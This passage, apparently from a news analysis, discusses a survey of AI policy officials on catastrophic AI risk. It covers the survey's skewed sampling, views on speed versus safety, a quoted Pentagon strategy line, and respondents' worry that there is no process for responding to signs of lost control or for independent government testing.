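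The survey can't show what officials in general believe. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, recruited respondents through professional networks, and more than 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence without proof that it is safe, supported the project. Still, respondents' answers weren't uniformly alarmed. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

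A government can take a side on the same question without giving a probability. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This statement compares two expected losses without quantifying either. American officials have access to forecasts through the Forecasting Research Institute, two of whose staff co-wrote the survey. But its work for them is mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever changed a public AI safety budget.

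Respondents were more worried about what would happen after a warning. They saw no process for deciding how to respond to a sign of lost control, and many said that the government couldn't test AI systems without relying on the companies that sell them. About three-quarters rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, the highest share for any measure. A government could pay for its own testing staff without first deciding whether 0.38% or 20% is the better estimate of the risk, and it would need that staff to find out whether either estimate should change.
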